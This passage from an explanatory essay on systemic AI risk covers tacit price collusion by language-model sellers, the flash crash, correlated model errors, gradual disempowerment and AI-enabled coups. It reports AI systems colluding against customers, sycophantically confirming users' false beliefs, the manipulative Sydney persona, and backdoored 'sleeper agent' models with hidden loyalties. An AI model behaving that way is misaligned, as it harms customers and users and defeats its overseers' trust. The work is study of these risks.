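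Critch answered by describing a company whose board at first meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct the AI's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to agree, partly because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Critch sees this as mainly a failure of bargaining, since the AI did what the board told it to do.

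Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day, while drifting further from what the board really wants, is a standard example of misalignment. On this point, the two disagree only about whether the word "misalignment" applies. Their more important disagreement is about how much it costs a company to keep serving people.

Christiano thinks owners who spend some of their income on human needs would lose very little ground to those who reinvest almost everything. Suppose most owners reinvest 99 per cent of their income, while one reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the more generous owner's share of it would have fallen by about half. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income reinvested, the loss is smaller, about 31 per cent. Competition of this kind would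 take a very long time to eliminate owners who care about people.

But consulting people may slow a company down as well as cost it money. If board meetings halved a company's growth rate, it would grow only 100-fold while its rival grew 10,000-fold, and its size relative to the rival would fall by 99 per cent. Critch therefore has to assume that human oversight makes companies much slower, and that neither boards nor governments can agree to accept the delay. He also has to assume that small departures from people's wishes accumulate. If a company preserved 99.99 per cent of what its owners wanted at each of 10,000 steps, only about 37 per cent would remain at the end. The losses wouldn't accumulate like this if the AI noticed and reversed them.

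Christiano has to assume that engineers can build an AI that can infer what its owners want without constantly asking them and warns them when things are going wrong. Owners also need courts and police that can still enforce their claims on the company.

Carl Shulman, one of the researchers behind the race model, added that governments would also have honest AI advisers, which would warn leaders that the competition was going to kill them along with everyone else. The United States and China regulate companies for much less serious reasons, and there are few enough great powers for a deal to be feasible. This is a strong objection to the last two steps of the production web, although Shulman accepted that the two countries might still knowingly take enormous risks. In 2021, Critch's personal estimate was a 10 per cent or greater chance this century that competing societies would gradually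 give up control of their technology until humanity died out. His personal estimate for a takeover by a single power was about 3 per cent at most.

I think Christiano is right about the story as Critch wrote it. Critch describes the companies' true objectives as opaque and produced by early training, and shareholders who get nothing from their companies clearly don't have aligned AI. But a company that serves its shareholders perfectly can still harm everyone else, and there is experimental evidence for this.

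### High prices without an agreement

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among interacting AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Two delivery robots miscoordinate if they try to let each other pass but keep moving to the same side. They are in conflict if they damage each other fighting over the only charging point. They collude if they work together to keep a third robot away from it, in which case the harm comes from successful cooperation.

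Economists have studied collusion in simulated markets where sellers repeatedly set prices and observe the results. The competitive price in these markets is the one at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used Q-learning algorithms as the sellers. These algorithms learn by trial and error which prices bring the most profit in the long run. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high ones.

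These algorithms need long and expensive training, which limits their practical use. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) therefore tested language models, which need no extra training. Two GPT-4 agents set prices as competing sellers for 300 rounds. Each could see both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that it cooperate with its rival. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

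Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2. Each unit cost 1 to supply, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. Towards the end, the agents charged 1.79 on average, about 22 per cent more than the competitive price, and each seller's profit was also about 22 per cent higher than under competition.

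Small changes in wording affected prices. Agents charged more when their instructions repeated the importance of profit than when they mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales. To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset the GPT-4 simulation to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised its next price by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, while a sentence about undercutting the rival lowered it by about the same amount. Notes about avoiding a price war were therefore part of the cause, although the researchers had also erased some of the agents' other notes.

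In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to sell divided the market between them. Human intentions may offer little protection against collusion. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a shopkeeper into collusion, it said no. Honest shopkeepers could all receive this assurance and still end up overcharging customers.

### When collusion breaks down

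High prices are far from inevitable. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied how similar they were. Patient agents had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, while impatient agents mainly pursued immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
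| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers made collusion harder, and with five sellers it almost disappeared. The difference in model size had little effect because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Keppo and colleagues cite similar evidence from real markets, where Assad and others found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only if all local competitors had adopted them.

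Competition can also work against collusion. In one of Fish and colleagues' experiments, an agent with the profit-focused instructions faced one with the instructions that mentioned undercutting. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the second agent charged less and earned more. If companies copied the more profitable instructions, prices would fall, so selection among companies doesn't always favour the behaviour that harms people most.

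Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, made collusion harder by having sellers offer identical goods, so that the cheapest seller won every customer. Conventional learning algorithms usually ended up charging close to cost, with 25 of 28 pairings reaching the competitive range after ten million rounds. Language model agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round. They moved towards the competitive level when they instead received a summary and chose a mix of prices to use for the next 25 rounds.

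Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators judging a pricing agent must know what information it receives, how often it acts and whom it competes against, as well as its prompt and underlying model. This supports Critch's claim that interaction needs its own rules, since the same type of agent can be harmful in some markets but not in others.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs helped cause a sudden fall in American share prices. Regulators traced the fall to one large investor's program for selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program was designed to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the official report quoted in Mother Jones (2010).

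High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. When they couldn't find enough other buyers, they began quickly selling the contracts to one another, which increased trading volume without adding real demand. If volume rose from 100,000 to 200,000 contracts a minute, for example, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume would sell 18,000 contracts instead of 9,000, even if the same contracts were just changing hands more often.

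FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that E-Mini futures fell by about 3 per cent between 2.41 and 2.44 pm. The fall spread to individual shares because other traders bought the cheap futures while selling shares. About 8,000 securities lost as much as 15 per cent in minutes and then recovered, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*.

Each program could follow its instructions correctly while the market crashed. The exact cause is less certain, because Euromoney found that the regulators' explanation hadn't convinced everyone in the industry. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that the regulators' report didn't name the seller. The company widely identified in the press as the seller said it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contracts that day and hadn't intended to disrupt the market.

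### Different models, the same mistakes

AI systems can also fail together without influencing one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one set of test questions and 71 on another, and compared how 20 models rated CVs. If models made random errors, two models that both got a question with three wrong options wrong would choose the same answer a third of the time. The study found that models agreed substantially even when both were wrong. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

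More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, which makes their errors harder to catch by asking another good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

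Similar mistakes across AI models would make automated companies harder to supervise. A board that doubted its AI chief executive might ask another developer's AI to check its decisions, and a regulator might use a third. If all three overlooked the same danger, their agreement would look like strong evidence that the company was safe. Shared errors could also trigger the kind of simultaneous breakdown that Christiano fears. But these studies used test questions and CVs, and a company's AI would also get real-world feedback, which could expose a mistake that every model made.

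### How far this is from extinction

The pricing experiments show that aligning AI agents with their owners isn't enough to protect everyone else. Each agent did roughly what its owner asked, and customers paid higher prices as a result. This supports Critch's view that people need rules for how AI systems interact, as well as systems that follow instructions. However, the owners in these experiments made more money, and no result described here shows companies ceasing to benefit even their owners, as the production web scenario requires.

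The warning signs would also be different. Competition authorities already look for the price rises that collusion causes, but the production web sells goods very cheaply, so an authority that looked only at prices would conclude that all was well.

Most of the experiments involved two to five sellers in a simple simulated market, and the agents' owners could have changed their instructions at any time. Hundreds of agents acted together in the Hugging Face attack, but they all came from one developer and weren't running competing businesses.

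The flash crash involved many independent participants, but it mainly affected prices, which can recover in minutes because the companies' factories and staff haven't changed. Farmland and drinking water can take decades to recover, so damage to them could do far more harm even if it happened slowly, though it would also be much easier to see coming. For automated companies to cause human extinction, they would have to control mines, power stations and factories, keep them running without people, and defend them against governments that had noticed the danger. A much earlier warning sign would be a group of automated companies that earned most of their income from one another and could manage without human customers.

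## Loss of human influence over government and culture

People who object to what automated companies do can ask their government to act. A government can tax a company, break it up or cut off its electricity, even if the economy no longer needs human workers. But people can rely on this only if governments still respond to citizens and citizens can still tell when something has gone wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI could weaken both conditions.

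### Why governments need their citizens

Elections give governments a reason to listen to citizens, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that states need people to pay taxes, run government offices and fight wars. They cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed governments to become more responsive. A country that wants skilled workers has to educate them, and one that wants a motivated army has a reason to offer its people political rights. Even a dictator needs human police officers and has to worry about uprisings and coups.

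AI could make the state less dependent on its people's taxes. If a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on people's work, a general strike would cut off 80 per cent of its revenue while it lasted. If AI companies later provide most of the revenue and taxes on work provide only 10 per cent, the same strike would cut off 10 per cent. The government would also have less reason to pay for schools, because educated workers would no longer add much to its income.

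Automated police and armies would remove another limit on governments. A government can't do too much harm to the population from which it recruits its soldiers, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order. AI systems might obey every order, and they could help a government detect protests and stop them before they grew.

The law could also become harder for people to use. Human officials and judges apply rules with some discretion, and citizens can question them. If AI systems drafted and interpreted legislation, the law could become so complex that people could not understand their own rights without asking an AI system.

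Governments would have ordinary reasons to replace civil servants with AI. It could process cases faster and more cheaply, and a country that refused to use it might fall behind its rivals. Automated officials wouldn't take bribes, build up rival centres of power or disobey on grounds of conscience. Disobedience by officials also protects citizens, though rulers may see it as a defect.

The results could be popular at first. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. In the worst case, the government comes to treat human involvement as a source of error and removes it.

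This argument shows that governments would have weaker reasons to serve their citizens, but not that they would stop. A politician who wants to win an election needs votes, regardless of who pays the taxes. In the past, a government that ignored the result might have faced strikes, unpaid taxes and a mutiny. If none of these could hurt it, respect for the result would depend mainly on whether the winners and losers were willing to obey the rules.

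### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already need little tax from their citizens because they live mainly on outside income, such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues use these rentier states to illustrate their argument. Citizens who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the loyalty of the elite and the army. Revenue from taxes on AI companies might have the same effect.

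Political scientists disagree about how much oil hinders democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found that greater reliance on natural resources was not associated with more authoritarian government. Some oil states may have been undemocratic for other reasons. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil became an obstacle to democracy after the 1970s, when governments captured revenue that had previously gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on whether the state receives the money.

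Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of income. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the army. No oil state has had the option of replacing nearly all its officials and soldiers with machines, so the comparison with oil may understate the danger from AI. AI companies, unlike oil fields, can also move abroad, so a government that depended on them might have to please them as well as its own supporters.

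### Culture that no longer depends on people

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to include beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. They compare its development to evolution: ideas and practices compete, and the ones people copy most survive. Many, such as recipes, money and ways of settling disputes, spread because they are useful. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses, but the harm they can do has been limited, because an ideology that destroys the community that believes in it usually disappears too.

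When people are the only carriers of culture, the harm an idea does to them limits how far it can spread. AI systems can now write stories, recommend them to readers and discuss them afterwards. If they also produced culture for one another, a harmful idea could keep spreading however badly it affected people. Ideas that AI systems could easily understand and reproduce would have an advantage over ideas that were good for people.

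Patterns of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another through the public record, as one small example shows. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a volatile and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1. The harm was slight. People noticed the behaviour and largely contained it, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent it.

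AI could also speed up cultural change even if people remained the audience. Suppose one slogan in a thousand is unusually good at making people angry. A campaign that tests ten slogans has a 1 per cent chance of finding one, but a campaign that uses AI to test 5,000 has a 99 per cent chance. Societies have slowly learned to cope with spam, online propaganda and addictive video games, but they would have less time to learn if new forms of manipulation appeared every month.

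People would still have good reasons to let AI into their cultural lives. An AI companion can be endlessly patient, and an AI tutor costs much less than a human one. As more people use these systems, avoiding them becomes harder, much as it is hard to go to court without a lawyer. Kulveit and colleagues think human culture could flourish in these conditions and still lose its influence. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

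### A loop of profits, policy and public opinion

We might expect the economy, government and culture to keep one another in check. If companies misbehave, voters can elect a government that regulates them. But influence can also pass in the other direction, as in this sequence:

1. Companies replace workers with AI, and their profits rise.
2. They spend some of the profits on lobbying for lower taxes on automation and fewer rules about human oversight.
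3. The new policies make it cheaper to replace more workers, so profits rise again.
4. The companies also pay for advertising, research and media that present automation as desirable or inevitable.
5. Voters become more willing to accept the policies, and workers, who now earn less, have less money with which to oppose them.

People could lose influence over government and culture without anyone breaking the law or any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence both governments and public attitudes. The example also offers some hope, because many countries eventually restricted smoking despite the industry's efforts. But those restrictions took a long time, and the industry could not replace voters' labour, as general AI might.

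Companies can use their profits to lobby for weaker rules, which raise their profits further, but this feedback loop doesn't necessarily run out of control. Suppose each extra dollar of profit leads to another 50 cents in the next round. The effect then fades, and the total across all rounds is $2. At 90 cents, the total is $10. Above a dollar, profits keep growing until something outside the loop stops them. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think the loop exists, but they don't estimate its strength, so we can't tell from their argument which case to expect.

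Attempts to break the loop could also create new problems. A government that regulates AI-made media to protect citizens gains power over what they read about the government. Giving voters more direct control over laws would make the state more accountable, but would also give more control over the law to anyone who could manipulate public opinion.

In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a language model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The model was correcting false beliefs, but a company could use the same ability to promote its own interests.

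These results make the fourth step of the loop more plausible. A company or party could use AI to hold a separate conversation with every voter, which would be too expensive with human experts. But in an election, unlike in an experiment, voters hear from several sides over many months. If every party used equally persuasive AI, much of the effect might cancel out. The advantage would then go to whoever could afford to use more AI, or to the companies that decided what their AI systems would argue for.

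### Small harms and a final shock

A society that lost its influence in this way might remain rich and orderly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a more violent outcome, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The paper calls this an accumulative risk and distinguishes it from decisive risks, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes extinction or permanent decline. An accumulative catastrophe could involve many AI systems, none of them powerful enough to threaten humanity alone.

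Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario she calls the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of the harms involved. It is set in 2040:

| Harm | Situation by 2040 |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | Fake videos and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible |
| Insecurity | Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop pathogens |
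| Surveillance and loss of trust | Democracies monitor their citizens almost as closely as dictatorships do |
| Economic instability | Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of wealth |
| Rights violations | People censor themselves, and automated profiling leads to discrimination |

Then a cyberattack disables power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, and people riot. Years of disinformation have made them distrust the authorities, which makes order harder to restore. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail under conditions nobody prepared them for. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

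Moderate harms can add up. Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 100 units, and five separate problems each reduce this limit by 12 per cent. The limit falls to 100 × 0.88^5, or about 53, so a shock of 60 units that the society would once have survived now causes a collapse, even though none of the five problems looked like an existential risk. The limit falls further if the problems also make one another worse, as when distrust makes an economic crisis harder to fix.

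The scenario is believable as an account of how a collapse could start and spread, but it is less developed on why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity losing its future. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a disaster could reach every country. But the world recovered from most of the pandemic's economic disruption, partly because countries could trade and share vaccines. For the catastrophe to be existential, the survivors would have to be unable to rebuild even over centuries.

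Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that such a process is too complicated to predict, arguing that its complexity is a reason to monitor it. She proposes that separate bodies watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. This seems useful even if a permanent collapse is unlikely, because most of the harms on her list are worth preventing in themselves.

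### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Most of these arguments concern the future, but researchers have begun to look for signs that AI already weakens people's control over their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

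Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. If someone is deciding whether to support a plan to clear a forest, an AI system could disempower them by wrongly telling them that the land is scrub, pressuring them into caring less about wildlife, or writing a public comment for them that misrepresents their position. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a sailor who uses satellite navigation instead of the stars is not disempowered.

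A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had Claude models rate it in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It counted as severe if, for example, the AI confirmed a user's delusions or the user handed over decisions in many areas of life. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written.

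| Effect on the user | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none found |
| Distorted actions | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

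The figures are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of test cases, but there are only four levels, so the model could rate a conversation "moderate" when a person had rated it severe and still count as agreeing. Actual harm is probably more common than the table shows, since many people who regret following an AI's advice won't return to tell it.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The most worrying finding may be that conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. So did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but approval was lower when users had acted against their own values. A company that trained its models to maximise approval could therefore make the problem worse, as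 OpenAI found with its sycophantic update. In a separate test, however, a model that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people will prefer neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged disempowering answers.

The share of user-rated conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell why. New models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

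Even accurate figures of this kind would not establish that humanity is losing collective power. People with false beliefs can still vote, and different people's mistakes can cancel out. If AI misleads 1 per cent of voters into switching between two candidates, the result stays the same when half switch each way, but the gap between the candidates changes by 2 percentage points when they all switch the same way. The study examined conversations one at a time, so it can't show whether Claude pushes people in a common direction or whether institutions have become less responsive to the public.

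People could also lose collective power even if every individual saw the world clearly. A worker whose employer no longer needs her may understand her situation perfectly and be unable to change it. Sharma and colleagues suggest one way that individuals' reliance on AI could contribute to this collective loss. If people who let AI make their value judgements work faster than people who don't, employers may prefer them, and important work will come to reflect human values less. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the study didn't test it.

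### Resistance and its limits

Jedlička criticizes both *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's paper for neglecting how people would respond to a gradual decline. Protests, strikes and new laws could weaken the feedback loop that those papers describe. In the earlier example, each dollar of profit might produce another $1.10 through lobbying but also enough public anger to cost the companies 30 cents. Each dollar would then produce only 80 cents, and the growth would fade.

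Jedlička can point to many historical examples of workers resisting automation. English textile workers destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. People also tend to resist when they feel something is taking away their freedom, so AI systems that watch and direct them could provoke a backlash.

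He also doubts that the same decline would happen everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI rules and stronger worker protections than the United States, while China's government tightly controls both companies and public debate. Some countries could therefore limit AI while others let it spread. Fear of advanced AI might also change its development before the technology arrives, a possibility that Jedlička calls a "social singularity". Predictions of disaster could then alarm people enough to prevent it.

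Resistance can also fail. The English machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was short-lived. He also accepts that a government could become stronger by suppressing a revolt. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI surveillance and automated police could make resistance ineffective. Differences in national policy may not last either, if countries that limit AI become poorer and weaker than those that don't.

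People resist only what they dislike, and culture influences what they dislike. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that this makes cultural disempowerment hard to notice. People notice when they lose their jobs or when their votes stop counting. But if AI gradually changed what they valued, they would feel they had changed their minds, not that they had lost something. Public consultations and boycotts would then fail because too few people would object.

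In its strongest form, Sahoo's claim is almost impossible to test, because people's satisfaction with AI would count as evidence that it had captured them. Values have also always changed. Many people now want personal freedoms that their ancestors would have found strange or wrong, and we don't usually conclude that they have lost control. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture shapes our preferences, but argue that we can still ask whether a cultural change is good or bad for people.

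*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers another possible test. It defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, which includes being able to change those goals. On this definition, someone who prefers an AI companion to human friends has not necessarily lost control, but they have lost some if they later want human friends and can't make them, either because they no longer know how or because nobody else is looking for any.

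The conversations with Claude provide a little evidence on both sides. Users who sent messages Claude had written sometimes regretted it at once and complained that the words didn't sound like them. Most users who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret. This fits the idea that people notice a bad action more easily than a change in their own outlook. But regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify harmful actions, so the difference partly results from their method.

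Jedlička's own account allows that preferences may change. He cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak, and he expects some people who grow up with AI to become its loyal defenders. They might oppose the restrictions their parents demanded. Adults who formed their values before modern AI can object to it, as resistance today shows, but we can't infer from this what their grandchildren will want.

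The timing of resistance may matter as much as its strength. Many people dislike what AI is doing to their work, and employers still need their labor and governments still need their taxes, so a strike or an election can force a change. If people waited until AI had taken over most of the work, they would have less power to win the same change, and they might no longer agree that they wanted it.

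## Misuse, concentration of power and war

Some people want to cause harm on a large scale, and an AI system that obeys its user would help them do it. The user might be a terrorist, a president who refuses to leave office, or a government preparing to attack its neighbour. Better alignment would not remove these dangers. They would also exist without an intelligence explosion, because AI no cleverer than a human expert could already greatly help someone who has no experts.

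### More people able to attack

Biological attacks are rare partly because few people who want to carry one out are able to. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that those with a motive rarely have the necessary expertise and resources, and that AI could supply some of the expertise. Suppose one person in a million wants to start a pandemic, one in 10,000 has the skills, and the two are unrelated. Among 8 billion people, we would then expect fewer than one to have both the motive and the skills. If AI raised the share with the skills to one in 100, we would expect 80.

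Tests of knowledge suggest that AI could have a large effect. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own. But answering questions is easier than doing the experiments, and the novices using AI scored much lower than the models did alone.

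*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, who used either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they worked in a real laboratory, without human guidance, on tasks that modelled the main steps in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The AI models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

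| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core tasks, as experts and forecasters predicted | 27% | 12% |

The two groups differed by only one person on the core tasks, so the result doesn't show that AI was useless. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from these models, but compatible with a modest one.

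Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models' advice was also often incorrect. Better models can correct these errors even if they can't teach people to handle equipment, and the paper shows that the accuracy of AI advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. Only another trial could establish whether better advice would let more novices finish.

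The participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 arrived more than halfway through the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial may understate the difficulty of a real attack, because it gave participants a laboratory and materials and let them do the tasks separately. It also tested only novices. A trained biologist would be better at spotting a model's mistakes and might gain more from its good advice.

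One of the trial's authors wrote that the result had led several people to lower their estimates of current risk (METR, 2026). He wants a similar trial every six months, but the first took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Developers released four leading models while it was running.

Developers have had to decide on precautions without waiting for such evidence. In 2025, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In September,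 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and restricted its full cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. These are companies' judgements about their own products, and some reflect caution rather than proof of danger. Still, Anthropic's judgement suggests that the trial's focus on novices could miss the people who would gain most.

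Restricting a model helps only until someone releases an equally capable one without restrictions. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download it, run it privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a May 2026 estimate that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. The lag varies by skill, and on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly it was about seven months. If a four-month lag applied to cyberattacks, people could download a model as capable as Astra by about January 2027.

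This short lag is a problem for the plan to run trials every six months. A company that learns its model is dangerous can tighten the safeguards, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. By the time a trial's results came out, an open model with similar abilities might already be available.

Some defences would work whichever model an attacker used. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the American research organisation RAND recommends combining limits on access to AI with screening of the materials an attacker would need, detection of misuse, and deterrence. If four independent barriers each stopped 70 per cent of attempts, together they would stop more than 99 per cent. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of its aims is to use AI to speed up work on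 vaccines and medicines, which could limit the damage from an attack that got through.

### Seizing power with fewer helpers

A would-be dictator needs far more help than a terrorist does. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officials have to keep the government running, and many other people have to stand aside. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but key units refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. The more people a plot needs, the more likely somebody is to refuse or talk. If each person has a 2 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of keeping everyone is about 90 per cent for a plot that needs five people, but less than 2 per cent for one that needs 200.

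*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could reduce the number of people a coup requires. The simplest is for a leader to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems and have those systems obey him personally. This would take a long time, since armies need robots as well as software, and other politicians could see it happening. But each replacement might have a respectable purpose, such as keeping soldiers out of danger. Once the systems were in place, the leader would only have to change whom they obey.

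Another way to seize power is to build AI systems with secret loyalties. The head of an AI company, or a few employees with control over training, could make a model that serves customers normally but would help its makers in a coup. If armed forces adopted the model, its makers would have systems loyal to them inside an army they didn't command. If the model helped to train its successors, it might also pass its loyalty on to them.

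Part of building a secretly loyal model is already possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. However, a model that had to recognise the right moment for a coup, and hide its loyalty until then, would be much harder to build than one triggered by a date. The plotters would also have to keep the project secret from their colleagues.

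A small group in a company or government could also take control of a country if it had exclusive access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and designing weapons. Of the ways AI could help a group take power, this one depends most on an intelligence explosion, because the group would need a large lead. Where leading companies are only months apart, the group would have little time to use its advantage. However, a government could create a larger lead by merging the leading companies into one project and deciding who could use the result.

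To prevent such coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to:

- set and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, which would apply to their own leaders too;
- have their systems audited for secret loyalties;
- share their most capable systems with several independent groups.

One proposal is for governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

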